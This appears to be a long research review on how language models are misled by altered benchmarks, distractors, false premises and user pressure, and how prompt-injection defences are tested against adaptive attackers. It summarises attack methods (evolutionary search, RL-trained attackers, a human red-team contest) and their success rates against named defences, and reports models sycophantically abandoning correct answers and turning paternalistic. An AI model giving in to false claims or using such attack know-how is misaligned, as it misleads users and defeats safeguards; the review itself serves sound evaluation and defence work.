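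Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each eight worked examples in the prompt. Most did worse on the new versions than on the original 100 questions. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%, and its best and worst results on the 50 versions were more than 12 percentage points apart. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

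They also tested the changes separately. Changing only the names lowered scores slightly, changing only the numbers lowered them more, and changing both lowered them the most. Adding clauses that made a problem longer and harder lowered scores further and made them more variable.

Accuracy fell most, by up to 65%, on GSM-NoOp, a version that adds a relevant-looking distractor to each problem. The models still struggled when the prompt contained several solved examples of the same question, or examples with similar distractors.

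From this, the researchers hypothesize that current models can't do "genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. The researchers define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, so a model that solves only familiar problems wouldn't be reasoning logically.

### How many of the drops are real?

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the 25 models. They left out OpenAI's four models because of cost and technical constraints, and one Microsoft model because they couldn't get it to run.

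Their first objection is that results on the 5,000 variants are not independent, because the variants come from only 100 templates. A model that can't do percentages will probably fail all 50 versions of a percentages problem, which is much weaker evidence than failing 50 unrelated problems. Each template also has only one original, so a few lucky answers on the originals can raise the score that the variants are compared with. Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty, and redrew the set of templates at random 2,000 times to see how much the results changed.

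The drop was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. However, when 20 models are tested, at least one is likely to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. After a correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

The other models may also have been affected, since scores fell for 19 of the 20, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 percentage points. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least 19 would fall only about twice in 100,000 tries. The scores aren't independent, because the models all answered the same questions, but so many falls still suggest a shared cause. The models might all have seen the original questions in training, or the variants might be harder.

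Drops of almost the same size can also differ in statistical significance. A drop of 6.9 points is significant for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, but a drop of 7.1 points is not significant for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The study gives good reason to doubt the size of the effect in any one model, but much less reason to think there was no effect.

### Larger numbers

The second objection is that the variants contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they had kept the numbers close to the original ranges to test reasoning rather than arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the sets by up to 12 percentage points.

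Even the Sophie problem shows this shift. In the original, the total is 62 and the answer is 14. The published template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so both are larger in every variant.

To measure how much this mattered, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score that rises with the size of its numbers:

number load = sum of log₁₀(n) for every whole number n in the question

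The numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62 give a load of 5.1, while a variant with 52, 47, 60 and 280 has a load of 7.6. The researchers then checked whether the eight significant drops remained significant after allowing for load.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Still significant after allowing for number load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | Yes |
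| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | No |

A "no" in the last column can mean that larger numbers explain the drop, or only that the estimate became less certain. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.33 times those on an original before adjusting for number size and 0.59 times after, so larger numbers seem to explain much of its drop. For Gemma 2B, the ratio changed little, from 0.42 to 0.49.

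The clearest sign of an arithmetic problem comes from phi-2. Its 20-point drop disappeared when the researchers had it write a short Python program to do the calculation. With one prompt, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. With another, it scored 66.0% and 63.8%. Phi-2 could often set up the altered problem correctly but then got the calculation wrong.

The other models failed in different ways. Gemma 2B no longer did worse on the variants when the prompt had it list the quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. Llama 3 8B often gave empty answers when asked for an unfamiliar format, and its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% with one of the new prompts. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the drop was significant only with the usual prompt, and larger numbers didn't explain it. The only explanation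 the researchers could find for these two models was patterns learned in training.

These explanations are tentative. Długosz and colleagues inferred them from the answers without looking inside the models, and some of the differences between prompts are small. They didn't test GSM-NoOp, any recent model, or any model above 27 billion parameters. When they repeated the original experiment, some scores were also very different, perhaps because the earlier paper didn't record exact model versions.

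### Recall, arithmetic or reasoning?

Changed numbers and changed riddles test different abilities. In the Sophie problem, the old method still works with new numbers, so having memorized it helps. In the altered lion puzzle, the memorized solution gives the wrong answer, and the model has to detect that it no longer applies. GPT-4o scored almost as well on school problems when their numbers changed, but solved fewer than a third of the altered puzzles. The easy mathematics and the badly worded puzzles explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

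The riddle study is stronger evidence than GSM-Symbolic that models rely on recall. People found the altered riddles easier than the originals, so greater difficulty can't explain why the models did worse on them. Greater difficulty can explain part of the drop in GSM-Symbolic, which also didn't separately check what each model had memorized.

Neither study shows that models are unable to reason. The altered riddles require very little reasoning. One asks how an egg can be left in a basket of six after five people have taken one each. Claude Opus 4.6 got about two thirds of the altered riddles wrong, but it is implausible that it lacked the ability to solve them. It probably gave a familiar answer without checking it. The improvement from the structured prompt supports this explanation, since telling a model not to use memorized solutions could hardly help if it had no other way to find the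 answer.

The GSM-NoOp result is harder to dismiss, because larger numbers are unlikely to explain a drop of up to 65%. But it is evidence of a failure only if the added clauses were irrelevant. If some resembled the returned loaves in the bakery example, using them was defensible.

It is still unknown how much of the problem remains when current models reason at length. OpenAI's o3 score of 59.7% shows that reasoning hadn't removed it in 2025, even allowing for some faulty puzzles. Nobody seems to have published results for the altered riddles with extended reasoning turned on. Testing each of the nine models with and without it would show whether it helps them catch the mistake.

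## How much do irrelevant or false statements mislead current models?

The altered riddles misled models by triggering answers they had learned in training. Adding a misleading statement to an ordinary question can also make a model answer incorrectly. Unrelated text usually reduces accuracy the least. A passage that looks like part of the problem reduces it more, and a false passage that supports a wrong answer can reduce it by more than 40 percentage points.

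What counts as a correct response depends on the kind of statement, and so does the mistake a model makes if it is too suspicious:

| Misleading text | Example | Correct response | Mistake from too much suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | A bakery sells 47 loaves on Monday and 38 on Tuesday, twelve of them rye. How many does it sell in all? | 85, as without the rye | Ignoring a fact that the problem needs |
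| False premise | In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won only two | Objecting to a premise that is true |
| Asserted wrong answer | What is the capital of Australia? I'm sure it's Sydney. | Canberra | Rejecting a correction that is right |

### Irrelevant facts in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 language models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Every problem had a second version with an irrelevant passage added, typically 37 words on top of about 226. Each model answered both versions five times with a request for a complete explanation and five times without one. Another language model graded the 45,402 usable responses, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

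| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |

Overall, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by up to 27.3 points. The effect is much smaller than the drops of up to 65% that Mirzadeh and colleagues found when they added irrelevant clauses to school problems. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't narrow the gap between the two versions.

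Models that reason by default lost about as many percentage points as the others:

| Type of model | Models | Original problem | With passage | Drop in points | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

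Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability "confers no protection", because the differences between the three drops could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). That conclusion depends on measuring the drops in percentage points. The last column instead divides each drop by the original score, which is closer to an attack success rate, and the reasoning models did better on that measure. Neither measure shows how reasoning for longer affects a single model, because the three groups contain different models.

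A reader who checked only that each solution was coherent would have missed most of the errors. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning shown hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that the models were also more confident. In a separate test, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier on average, which isn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.071). Perceived difficulty is also a rough measure of confidence in an answer.

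The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that a model had rated as easy, from 66.6% to 49.0% in the easiest quarter, compared with 38.1% to 32.0% in the hardest. This is partly because the models had fewer correct answers to lose on the hardest problems, 42% of which they had never solved in the original version, compared with 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu left out the problems a model had never solved, the pattern weakened and was only marginally significant.

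The main uncertainty, as with the clauses that Mirzadeh and colleagues added, is whether every passage was really irrelevant. Most readers can't check, because Akimitsu shares the problems only with researchers who ask for them, so that models can't train on them.

### Remarks that work on any problem

Each of Akimitsu's passages was specific to one problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) instead looked for short remarks that would cause errors on any math problem. Their method, CatAttack, searches for these remarks using a cheaper model and then tests them on stronger ones.

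The researchers started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3, a model without extended reasoning, had answered correctly. GPT-4o altered each problem and revised it up to 20 times if V3 still got it right. V3 eventually got 574 of the problems (35%) wrong. The researchers then gave the altered versions of those 574 to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, which got 114 wrong.

Only roughly 55 of these 114 apparent errors were genuine. When people checked the altered problems that R1 had failed, only 60% still had the same meaning as the original, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those.

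Rajeev and colleagues picked three of the successful alterations that didn't depend on the problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong number as the answer. They added each one to 225 new problems. The error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% for R1, and from about 2.8% to 8.0% for a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

The increase from 1.5% to 4.5% is three percentage points, or 200%. The paper describes it as an increase of more than 300%, but 300% is the ratio of the two figures.

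The 4.5% also counts a problem as failed if any of the three remarks led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. Suppose the remarks had no effect and R1 made random errors on 1.5% of attempts. The chance of at least one error in three attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%

The same calculation for the Qwen model gives 8.2%. These figures nearly match the reported ones, so the comparison is fair only if the baseline also gave the models several chances. The paper reports only that the baseline comes from ten runs per problem.

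The results for single remarks don't have this problem. R1's error rates with them were 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times the baseline, so the most effective remark raised the error rate from 1.5% to about 3%, or roughly three more problems out of 225. If the results are in the same order as the paper's list of remarks, the cat fact had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. The most effective remark was the one suggesting a wrong number, which is closer to an asserted wrong answer than to an irrelevant fact.

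The remarks also made some responses longer. 16.2% of R1's responses at least doubled in length, as did 9.9% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% of those from o3-mini. This could raise the cost of running a model even when its answer stays correct, though response lengths also vary between runs on the same problem.

CatAttack shows that an attacker can find some misleading text on one model with little compute and reuse it on another. The evidence that a single remark can mislead a model on any problem is weak, and the error rates remained low.

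### When longer reasoning builds on a distractor

Distractors do more harm when they resemble the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 existing tests covering reasoning, answering from documents, tool use, and social bias and similar problems. Each distractor was a random document, a random chat, or text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. For the bakery question, this last kind might be a paragraph about another bakery's sales.

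| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's outputs | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the model in the last row. The scores are harmonic means, which one very low result can pull down sharply. This model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With ordinary averages, its overall score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop also shrinks, from 38% to 29%.

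The effect also varied a lot between tasks. Similar text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that required combining several documents. The drop may have been larger on the document questions because the model had to decide which documents to use, whereas a math problem contains everything needed to solve it.

Lee and colleagues also claim that even random text weakens a model's safeguards, but the result they cite, Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias, is for the similar text. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0 and random chats to 84.0.

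Lee and colleagues grouped questions by how closely the distractor resembled the question. When the resemblance was closer, models reasoned for longer and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer responses, so the extra reasoning wasn't just due to having more to read. The researchers infer that a model treats similar text as a possible clue, draws conclusions from it, and uses them in later steps. In the bakery example, it might work out the other bakery's total and then add it to the answer.

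Two further results fit this account. A small Qwen model put more weight on the distractor's tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Giving models tools and letting them plan in several steps raised their scores on the original questions but lowered them when there was a distractor. A mistaken idea from one step could influence what the model looked up next.

But a confusing input could have caused both the extra reasoning and the errors, as with the unusually long reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues saw in some of their tests. When they varied reasoning effort directly, more reasoning usually helped, although their models had clear instructions about what to ignore.

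Lee and colleagues then tried to make three models more robust. They tested a prompt designed for working with long documents, fine-tuning on questions with distractors, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Their own method, RARE, adds a reward for picking out the helpful information before answering. These are the scores with similar text:

| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward for correct answers | With RARE added |
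|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's outputs | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

RARE gave the best result for all three models, but for the two smaller ones most of the gain came from simply rewarding correct answers. The largest model gained only 2.8 points in total. The researchers report that RARE also improved scores without distractors, so some of the gain may reflect greater general ability.

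Distractors lower accuracy far more when they also contain instructions. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted an unrelated task, such as a logic puzzle, with an instruction that conflicted with the main task. This is closer to prompt injection than to an irrelevant fact. The attacker could only add text to the user's message and had no access to the model's parameters. On a test of general knowledge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%, depending on the task inserted, while DeepSeek R1's fell from 89.2% to below 1%.

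Zhang and colleagues argue that injected complex tasks divert a model's reasoning. However, R1's accuracy on this test also fell below 1% when the injected commands contained no complex task, so the instruction itself probably caused most of the drop. The researchers also report that training smaller models to ignore such insertions raised robustness by more than 50 points on difficult attacks.

### False premises

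A question with a false premise has no direct answer, so the model has to notice the mistake before it can respond correctly. Researchers developed tests for this in 2023, including FalseQA and CREPE. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) notes that even models trained to find false premises struggled to do so reliably. Later work on health questions found that models agreed with false claims more often when the question stated them more strongly.

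Reasoning models are better at judging whether a claim is true, but they may still miss a false claim inside a question. A model might correctly answer that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, but when asked what year she won her third, still give a year because the question calls for one.

Graders usually accept several kinds of correction. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a response passes if it corrects or rejects the premise or reframes the question, even implicitly. An implicit correction such as "She won in 1903 and 1911" would probably pass.

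With this way of scoring, a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score on a test containing only false premises. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that many tests have this weakness to some degree, since they contain far more false premises than ordinary use does. The usual way to catch false premises is to have a model list a question's assumptions and then fact-check each one. The paper's central claim is that unreliable checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

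For example, suppose a model answers every question with a true premise correctly but never notices a false one. A developer adds a checker that catches 80% of false premises but also wrongly objects to 10% of true ones. On 1,000 questions, the number of correct responses would be:

| Share of questions with a false premise | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 850 |
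| 5% | 950 | 895 |

The checker scores very well on a balanced test but lowers the model's overall accuracy when only 5% of premises are false. To improve accuracy at that rate, it would have to wrongly object to fewer than about 4.2% of true premises.

This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. A needless objection to a question about Curie is a minor annoyance, but accepting a false claim about a medicine could hurt someone, so a developer might reasonably tolerate more needless objections on medical questions.

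Current models show a similar trade-off when told to be more critical, though the evidence comes from conversations that weren't mainly tests of false premises. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Instructing the models to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also significantly increased cold or paternalistic responses in seven. Such responses had been rare before, and about half of the new failures were severe.

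### Wrong answers in a document

False statements do the most harm when they point directly to a wrong answer. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave three open models questions about facts, morality and short invented scenes. Each question came with a passage presented as extra information. Some passages contained a false statement supporting a wrong answer, while others were true, irrelevant, or meaningless filler.

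The relevant false passages lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages and filler changed it by no more than 6 points, except for one 19-point change. It made little difference whether the false passage read like a rumor, propaganda or satire. The small effect of filler suggests that longer text was not the main cause of the drop on the economics exam, though the tasks are different.

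Some of the answers counted as wrong are defensible. One test uses invented scenes, and the model decides which of two people or things a sentence is about. If a passage adds new information about an invented scene, the model may be right to use it. Factual questions are a clearer test, and on those, plain false statements lowered scores by 12 to 16 points when Llama 3.3 wrote them and by 15 to 26 points when the other two models did.

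Whether a model should believe a document also depends on its instructions. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) told models to answer only from the documents provided and replaced the real people and places in those documents with invented ones, so a model that answered from memory would be wrong. Each question took two to four steps, such as finding the company that distributed a film and then the person who founded it. They also added documents that branched off at one of the steps and led to a wrong answer.

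| Documents provided | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Invented facts | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| Invented facts and misleading branches | 19.3% | 47.7% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

In the paper's main results, Gemini's score on the version with misleading branches is lower, at 44.3%. By either figure, the branches reduced its score less than the switch to invented facts did.

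Models may have done worse with invented facts because they trusted their memory over the documents. But they may also have done worse because memory could no longer help them, whereas a model can answer some of the original questions without reading the documents. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that the whole drop came from models being misled.

### Wrong answers from a user

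Users can also mislead a model by insisting on a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems along with a student's claim that the work was wrong. Some models agreed with the student even on problems they had solved correctly themselves, so their ability to solve the problems did not fully predict how well they resisted the student's claim.

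*Not One Belief* found that in its tests even an objection that offered no alternative could make models abandon correct answers. Neither challenging a wrong answer nor asking again led them to correct it. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check an answer.

The user's approval may not be the only reason models give in. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models respond to any new claim in their input, whoever makes it. Becker and colleagues' results fit this idea, because their passages misled models even though no user endorsed them.

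Measuring how often false statements mislead a model requires more than counting how often it changes its answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, because a model that never changed its answer would also reject valid corrections. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also separates adopting the user's wrong answer from retreating to "uncertain". For example, if a user claims that Australia's capital is Sydney, a model might change its answer from Canberra to "uncertain", which loses the correct answer without adopting the user's.

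A low rate of changed answers can also overstate a model's robustness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only when the user's influence outweighs the model's confidence in it. A new version of a model might therefore change its answers less often because it is more confident, even if it gives the user's claims as much weight as before. It would then be as easy to mislead as the old version on questions where it is unsure.

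### Does repeating a wrong answer make it more convincing?

One might expect a model to give in eventually if a user repeats a wrong answer often enough. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, show that this isn't always so. They put a question in the prompt, followed by N identical copies of an assertion such as "The answer is Sydney." They then looked at

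gap(N) = model's score for the asserted answer − model's score for its original answer

The model favors its original answer when the gap is negative and the asserted answer when it is positive. Hu and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the gap approaches a limit that depends on the question and the model. Enough repetition will change the answer if this limit is positive, but if it is negative, the model will keep its original answer however many more copies the user adds.

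This happens because a language model combines information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages. If a list starts with a 3 and more and more 7s are added, the average gets closer to 7 but never goes past it. Similarly, once a repeated assertion dominates the average, further copies change almost nothing.

The researchers tested the theory on six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 repetitions. In cases where repetition might turn a correct answer into a wrong one, their predictions of whether it would were right 80% to 83% of the time on average. These figures don't measure how often the models were misled. For five of the six models, the reported scores imply that about 90% or more of the correct predictions were of the same outcome, presumably that the answer would change. The results are therefore weak evidence that the method can identify which answers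 will hold.

The proof also assumes an unlimited context window, and some of the models were not trained as chatbots. We can't infer from the study how often a current commercial model would give in, but it does show that repeating a claim more times doesn't always make a test harder. The theory doesn't cover users who offer new arguments or invented evidence instead of repeating a claim.

### Warning the model

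The simplest defence against false documents is to tell the model that they may be unreliable. Becker and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning on groups of three copies of a model that discussed a question before answering. When all three had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points if they voted on the answer, and by up to 28 if the last speaker decided. The false passages had lowered these groups' accuracy by 14 to 47 points, so the models still made many of the resulting errors even with the warning.

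The warning had no significant effect when the passage was true or there was no passage. This is a better result than *FIGS* found for a general instruction to prioritize accuracy, perhaps because the warning cast doubt only on the extra information. It also worked better than the prompt that Lee and colleagues tried, which was meant to help models use long documents rather than to make them distrust what they read.

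Adding another model to list unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points for two of the three models. Becker and colleagues think this step came too late, after the other models had already stated their answers.

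## How is robustness measured against an attacker who adapts?

In most tests of misleading statements, researchers wrote the text in advance and gave every model the same version. An adaptive attacker would revise the text after each reply, so these tests usually make a model, or a defence added to it, look more robust than it is.

### Why old attacks overstate robustness

A defence can learn to handle a fixed list of attacks without becoming robust, as Jia and Liang's retrained reading system did. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) showed how easy such lists can be to beat. Its defence protects AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. A second language model removes suspicious text from a tool's output before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo, a widely used test that plants instructions in an agent's data, this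 cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. On another test, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 68.8% to 16.3%, and the researchers attribute the remainder to harmless actions that the test counts as attacks.

They took these results as a sign that the tests were too weak. They proposed a harder test that starts with known attacks, moves on to more deceptive ones, and finally has a language model revise the attack using feedback from the defence.

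### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the best-known study of adaptive attacks in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

| What the defence does | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
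| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Has a separate model look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% to 94% for the others |
| Runs a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

The attackers came from four families, all of which work in a loop. They propose inputs, score the results, and use the most promising inputs to propose new ones.

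- Gradient methods include GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only against RPO because they consider such methods unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. For each case it ran 32 sessions of five attempts. Its scores used the probabilities that the target assigned to particular outputs, so it needed more access than an ordinary customer has.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model write variations on the best ones. It had up to 800 queries per case and learned mainly from the target's responses. Against filters, it also saw how confident the filter was.
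- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their text and resubmit it.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest for two defences that change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the input so the model can tell which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

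The detailed results show that this contrast depends on the model underneath. Each cell gives the success rate of the fixed attack, then that of the search:

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a model whose developers had already trained it against prompt injection. The fixed attack rarely worked on it even without Spotlighting, so the prompt explains little of that result. Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack had a 0% success rate in all three settings, while the search had very different success rates across them. Spotlighting seems to have helped that model, although Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger search would break it too.

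They also warn that their scores are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they ran each defence on the tests from its original paper and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The 71% for PIGuard and the 100% for Circuit Breakers come from different tasks and different attackers, so they don't show which defence is better. The study shows only that each of the 12 defences fails against at least one attacker.

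It also left out defences that make the agent settle on a plan before it reads any outside text. In most of the chosen cases, the attack couldn't have succeeded against these defences, because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. They suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next.

As a group, people did better than the search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 cases that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But this compares a large group of people with a single run of the search. Only three people individually attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

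### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴺ

If a model resists 99% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

This assumes that all inputs are equally vulnerable. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow the chance to vary between inputs according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The two numbers in Beta(0.5, 49.5) set its shape, and its average is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 49.5), or 1%. About half of the inputs then have a chance below 0.5%, while about one in 40 has a chance above 5%. For this example, their formula for the share of inputs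 that survive 100 attempts works out as

(49.5 ÷ 50) × (50.5 ÷ 51) × … × (148.5 ÷ 149) = 57%

So the attack succeeds on about 43% of inputs within 100 attempts. Each factor is the share of remaining inputs that resist the next attempt. This share rises from 99% to 99.7% because the attack succeeds on the easiest inputs early.

| Attempts per input | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
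| Chances vary as Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 1% | 8.8% | 43% | 78% |
| One input in 100 always falls, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who tries each input once can't distinguish between these three models.

The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack succeeds more often. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on 159 harmful requests. On a single attempt, random changes to the letters of a request worked less often than text from a model trained to write attacks. By 15 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on more requests than the trained model, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

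Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of computation, so Feng and colleagues used the first 100 to predict the rest. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true one, was wrong by 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk because it assumes that if the first 100 attempts at a request fail, all later ones will too.

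The Beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried it on a stronger attack, which succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and never succeeded in 100 attempts for many others. One Beta curve couldn't describe both groups. The method also assumes that attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed, and the prediction would then be too low.

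### What zero successes can show

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

When every attack in a test fails, the upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If all 300 attacks fail, the rate could therefore still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

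*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of keeping a model from revealing secrets, using an adaptive attacker that developed its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of thumb, its true leak rate is at most 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

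That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. It also assumes independent attempts, but an adaptive attacker's attempts build on one another, so 15,000 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Similarly, trying ten requests 30 times each provides much less evidence than trying 300 different requests.

Sometimes an attack fails because its search isn't working. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, tried an adaptive attack that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against static attacks.

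### What should a report contain?

A reader needs several things to judge a claim that a defence works:

- The threat model should say whether the attacker knows how the defence works. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON without using that knowledge, they succeeded 76% of the time. With it, they succeeded 95% of the time.
- The report should state the budget and give the success rate at several budgets, since a single figure can hide a reversal like the one at 15 attempts.
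- A worst-case score should count an input as broken if any attack breaks it. If a search breaks 60 of 100 inputs, people break 50, and 40 of these are the same, the worst-case score is 70. Averaging the two attacks would give 55.
- Both people and programs should attack the defence. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try. They also recommend telling human attackers which defences are in place, which their own contest didn't do.
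- If a program decides which attacks succeeded, the report should say how often people disagree with it.
- The report should give the share of harmless requests that the defence blocks and the share of ordinary tasks that the model still completes.

### When the judge makes mistakes

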